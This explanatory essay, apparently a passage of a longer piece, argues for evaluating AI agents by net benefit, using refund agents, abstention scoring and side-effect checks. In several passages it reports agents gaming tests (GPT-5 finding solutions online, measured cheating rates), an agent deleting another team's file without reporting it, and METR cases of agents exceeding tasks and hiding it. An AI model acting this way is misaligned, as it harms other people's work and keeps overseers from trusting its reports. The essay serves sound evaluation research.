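The length of an evaluation determines which harms the evaluators see. A refund may look correct when the agent issues it and turn out to be fraudulent two months later. Over a longer period, customers may learn which excuses the agent accepts and make more dishonest requests. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a review in which only 5% of agent evaluations covered behaviour over time.

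The shop also has to decide whose gains and losses to count. A wrongly refused refund saves the shop money and costs the customer the same amount, so it looks harmless to anyone who counts only the shop's profits.

### Acting or asking for help

The net benefit formula also works for an agent that can either act or ask. Correct actions replace true positives, and wrong actions replace false positives.

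Suppose the shop tests two agents on 1,000 requests. Agent A acts on all of them and is right 97% of the time. Agent B acts on 800, is right 99% of the time, and hands the other 200 to staff. A correct action is worth 1, for the staff time it saves. A request that staff handle is worth 0, because they would have handled it anyway. The comparator is staff handling everything, so each agent's total is its gain over the comparator:

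gain = correct actions − (wrong actions × cost of a wrong action)

If a wrong action cancels the benefit of 19 correct ones, agent A's total is 970 − (30 × 19) = 400 and agent B's is 792 − (8 × 19) = 640. If a wrong action cancels the benefit of only 3 correct ones, agent A has the higher total, 880 to 768. The totals are equal when a wrong action cancels the benefit of about 8 correct ones.

An agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least cost / (cost + 1), which is the threshold probability.

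| Cost of a wrong action | Threshold probability | Agent A | Agent B | Staff handle everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 880 | 768 | 0 |
| 8.1 | 89% | 727 | 727 | 0 |
| 19 | 95% | 400 | 640 | 0 |
| 50 | 98% | −530 | 392 | 0 |
| 100 | 99% | −2,030 | −8 | 0 |

On a decision curve, agent A's line starts at 970 and agent B's at 792. Both fall slowly at first and then steeply as the threshold approaches 100%, crossing at 89%. Agent A's line reaches zero at 97% and agent B's at 99%. Above 99%, the shop should leave everything to its staff. An agent that could act as freely as A when errors do little harm and as cautiously as B when they do a lot would do at least as well as either at every threshold.

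Accuracy can't show how much a wrong refund must cost before agent B becomes the better choice. If the shop counts every handover as a failure, agent A scores 97% and agent B 79%, so A ranks higher. If it scores only the requests on which an agent acted, A still scores 97% but B scores 99%, so B ranks higher. Neither ranking changes with the cost of a wrong refund.

Even 1,000 requests may be too few to choose between the two agents. With a penalty of 19 for each wrong action, agent B's lead of 240 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 480 if the agents' errors are unrelated. The interval is this wide because the result depends on only 38 wrong actions.

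Handing over a request may also have a cost, because staff may have to read through what the agent has already done. If this costs half as much as a correct action gains, the two agents tie when a wrong action costs about 13, up from about 8. Staff make mistakes too. A wrong refund by an employee costs 20 instead of 19, because it does the same damage without saving any staff time. If staff get more than 6% of the 200 requests wrong, agent A is the better choice even when its wrong actions cost 19. Staff could easily exceed that error rate, since agent B probably hands over the hardest requests.

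### Scoring a model that declines to answer

Some tests of language models already penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score as:

score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

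Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. A wrong answer cancels one right answer, which implies a threshold of 50%. In the first results, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. That result seems correct, although Jackson and colleagues call it a limitation of the score. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, most of those models were worse than no answer on these questions.

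Models have improved a great deal since then. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a right one earned, its score would be 43. If a wrong answer lost more than about 6.6 times as many, the score would fall below zero, and a user would do better with a model that never answered. A pharmacist checking drug doses might well set the penalty higher.

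The model might have abstained more often if it had been told that errors carried such a heavy penalty. Evaluators could test this by stating the penalty in the instructions and varying it between runs. A model that can estimate how likely its answers are to be correct should answer fewer questions as the penalty rises.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it is tiny by current standards, is third at 8%. It probably declines to answer most of the questions. A model that never answered would have a rate of zero, so the hallucination rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

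The right penalty depends on the task. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can still be useful when someone is writing new code. A single overall ranking ignores such differences. Raschka's *aa intelligence index* lists the weights in the company's index of model intelligence, which include 15% for FrontierCode and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. A 10-point gain on FrontierCode therefore offsets a 30-point rise in the hallucination rate. The shop has no reason to think that this trade-off suits refunds.

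### Outcomes beyond right and wrong

The act-or-ask calculation requires every action to be either right or wrong. But an agent with access to email and a payment system can also pay the wrong amount, promise a refund that never arrives, or send one customer's address to another. Evaluators can give each of these outcomes its own value and add them up:

gain = sum over all outcomes of (frequency with the agent − frequency with the comparator) × value

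A single curve can show the effect of changing only one of these values. A more serious problem is that nobody can list in advance everything an open-ended agent might do. Someone has to read a sample of the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did, to find outcomes missing from the list.

Reading transcripts can also show that an agent passed a task without solving it as intended. NIST, the US standards agency, found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 passed a cybersecurity challenge by finding the solution online, which its scores alone would not have revealed. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a rule for the same problem in coding, which gives a run zero if the agent has unfairly looked up the solution.

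When people disagree about the values, evaluators can use a range, as with medical thresholds. Agent B is better than agent A at every cost from 10 to 50, but if the managers' estimates run from 3 to 19, the choice depends on which estimate is right. When the shop and its customers bear different costs, evaluators should report the results for each separately.

Some people will refuse to trade certain harms against staff time, however much time an agent saves. The shop could instead set a limit, such as one leak of customer data per 100,000 requests, and choose the most valuable agent that stays within it. Such limits take a lot of testing to verify. To show with 95% confidence that an agent meets this one, the shop would need about 300,000 requests without a leak.

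### Groups, rare disasters and repeated runs

An agent can be worth using on average and still harm some of the people it serves. Suppose 900 of agent A's requests are in English, and it gets 98% of those right and 88% of the other 100, for the same overall accuracy of 97%. If each request it gets right counts as 1 and each error as −19, its total is 540 for the English requests and −140 for the others. The shop could raise the overall total from 400 to 540 by sending the non-English requests to staff.

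An average cost can also hide a rare disaster. Agent A's 30 wrong refunds might cost 19 each, or 29 of them might cost 5 each and the last one 425, for the same average. But if the expensive error occurs only once in 1,000 requests on average, a test of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of missing it, and agent A will then seem to be worth about 825 instead of 400. Evaluators should therefore describe the costliest errors individually and say how large a loss the test could have missed.

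Results can also vary when an agent repeats the same task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. One always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. If they attempt each task five times, the first succeeds every time on 80% of the tasks and the second on about 33%. The first may be easier to manage, because staff can learn which tasks to do themselves.

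Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a test of 34 very long programming tasks, with results given as the average, best and worst of five runs. The best run matters to a programmer who can compare five attempts and keep one. A shop whose agent issues refunds can't pay five different refunds and then choose between them, so it should look at the average and the worst.

### Irreversible actions and side effects

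How sure an agent should be before it acts should depend on how easily someone can undo the action. If an agent moves the wrong file to the recycle bin, a person can restore it. If that mistake does about as much harm as one success does good, the agent should be at least 50% sure. If permanently deleting the wrong file does as much harm as 500 successes do good, the agent should be at least 99.8% sure or ask first. Evaluators can list the irreversible actions available to an agent and record how often it takes each one without permission or a backup.

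Reward Hacking in the Wild, a project that collects public complaints about AI agents, rates incidents partly by whether the user could recover from them. The project's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts 3,607 incidents, with the following ratings.

| Severity | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 1,468 |
| Minor | Recoverable loss | 1,373 |
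| Significant | Real cost to recover | 618 |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 121 |
| Unrated | No usable rating | 27 |

If a minor incident counts as 1, a significant one as 10 and a severe one as 100, severe incidents account for 62% of the total harm, although they are only 3.4% of the reports. Those weights are illustrative, but any weights that rise steeply with severity give a similar result. The data are rough because nobody verified the reports, a language model assigned the ratings, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. The number of tasks that went well is unknown, so the figures can't be used to calculate the risk per task.

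A side effect is a change that the task did not require. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Anyone who measured only the free space would have recorded a success.

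To find side effects, evaluators can compare the whole system before and after the task, set aside the changes the task required, and ask a person to judge the rest. They should do the same for the employees the agent is compared with, because employees also delete files that other people need. A before-and-after comparison misses anything that leaves the system, such as an email or a password sent to a stranger, so evaluators also need a log of the agent's actions.

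### Harm in current agent tests

Many agent tests now give no credit for a success that involves serious wrongdoing. CHAI counts a goal as completed only if the agent took no unsafe, unauthorised or prohibited action. In a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. For FrontierCode, more than 20 people who maintain open-source software projects wrote tasks and decided which faults would make them reject a change. An agent whose change has any of these faults scores zero on that task.

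Giving zero for harm is much better than rewarding it, but an agent that does nothing also gets zero. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a test of web agents in which an agent that declined to answer and one that leaked a user's credit card details both scored zero. An evaluation meant to guide a decision needs to give the leak a negative score.

FrontierCode's zero is easier to defend, because a maintainer normally reviews a change before anyone uses it, so a bad change does little harm beyond wasting the maintainer's time. But counting that time can still change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent submits changes for 100 tasks and maintainers accept 50, while another submits 60 and they accept 45. The first agent has more successes, but if each rejected change does half as much harm as an accepted one does good, the first agent's net benefit is 50 − 25 = 25 and the second's is 45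 − 7.5 = 37.5. A bad change could do far more harm if an agent puts its own changes into use without review.

CHAI also recommends cost per success, which is the total cost of running an agent divided by the number of tasks it completes. This figure leaves out the damage from failures. Suppose each refund agent costs 20 cents per request to run. The cost per success is then $0.21 for agent A and $0.25 for agent B. If each wrong refund does $40 of damage, including that damage raises the figures to $1.44 for A and $0.66 for B. Adding $2 of staff time for every request that B hands over raises B's figure to $1.16, which is still below A's.

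An evaluation should measure cheating separately, because an agent that cheats well may get full marks on an ordinary test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests that opened in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

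These differences are large enough to matter to a buyer, and the test directly measures what agents do. But the rate counts every instance of cheating equally, whether the agent tampered with a score or destroyed another team's work. It also doesn't measure how much useful work the agent did, so an agent that did nothing would have a cheating rate of zero. Buyers also need a measure of completed tasks.

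The estimates are also less precise than they look. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Evaluators would need new scenarios to learn how an agent behaves outside these 25, because more repeats would only show how consistently it behaves within them. Vaid's results suggest that an agent with a low rate on its own could still cheat often in a team.

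Medical evaluations are further from this standard. In a review that CHAI cites, 83% of agent evaluations included technical measures, 53% included safety measures, and economic and human-centred measures each appeared in 30%. *Agentic AI in medicine*, which covers 557 studies, reports that most still emphasise measures such as accuracy, AUC and the F1 score. A hospital that relied on such studies would know how often an agent gives the expected answer, but seldom whether using it would benefit patients or staff.

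### Monitoring after release

A test before release can't cover every request an agent will receive, and the requests will change. The shop could check a random sample of 1,000 of the agent's decisions each month, which would measure an error rate of 3% to within about one percentage point. It should also check every refund above a certain amount, because a random sample will contain few of the most expensive errors.

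The shop could have staff handle a random sample of requests without the agent, as a concurrent control group. When the agent hands over a request, it can record what it would have done. The shop can then compare these records with staff's decisions to learn whether the agent asks for help too often, which it could not learn from the agent's actions alone.

Collections of incidents help evaluators find failures that nobody thought to test for. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. METR scored each case on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. In 25 cases, the agent did both. Evaluators can turn these cases into new test scenarios, but they can't tell from them whether agents are getting safer without also counting the tasks that went well.

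CHAI advises organisations to base their pass marks on their own current results, and to revisit them as the mix of cases changes and as the system is used more or less heavily. Organisations should also repeat their tests when the developer updates the model, because the new version may act differently in the same situation.

### The case for keeping accuracy metrics

Accuracy metrics have advantages over the evaluation described here. A developer can compute them for thousands of stored cases in an afternoon without risk to anyone. They also allow comparisons between organisations. Two hospitals that put different values on a missed diagnosis can still compare the sensitivity of the same model, but their figures for its total value will differ even if it performs identically in both.

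Accuracy figures also help developers find faults, as step and component scores do. For example, Agent A's 88% accuracy on requests in other languages points to a problem that its total of 400 does not show. The totals also depend on accuracy, because calculating them requires counting right and wrong actions.

All of this depends on reliable labels. A coding benchmark that accepts bad changes will mislead developers about what to improve. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, after maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. That much expert labour removes some of the cost advantage.

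Accuracy metrics are therefore best used in development and early screening. A shop can reject an agent without a trial if it gets half of the shop's stored requests wrong. But when several agents pass, small differences in accuracy are a poor reason to choose one, because the more accurate agent can be less valuable if the agents hand over different shares of their work or make errors of different severity.

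### Evidence for low, medium and high stakes

The amount of evidence an organisation needs depends on how much harm an error can do and whether anyone can undo it.

| Stakes | Example | Evidence before wide use | Checks during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: errors are cheap and easy to undo | Sorting email into folders | Accuracy on recent messages from the same users | Occasional spot checks |
| Medium: errors cost money, but people can usually correct them | Paying small refunds | Repeated runs of complete tasks in a simulated shop, with results at several error costs, then a gradual release beside a random control group | Random audits and a review of every large loss |
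| High: errors can be fatal or irreversible | Choosing drug doses for sepsis | Tests of known dangerous scenarios, a silent run alongside doctors, then a randomised trial that measures patients' outcomes | A continuing control group where ethical, and human approval for irreversible actions |

An organisation can often lower the stakes more easily than it can improve the agent. If the shop limits the agent to refunds of $50 and holds each payment for a day, no single mistake can cost much, and staff have time to stop it. Scale raises the stakes. A $1 error hardly matters once, but an agent that makes it in 0.1% of 10 million transactions loses $10,000. If one faulty rule causes all of those errors, they may happen before anyone reads the first complaint.
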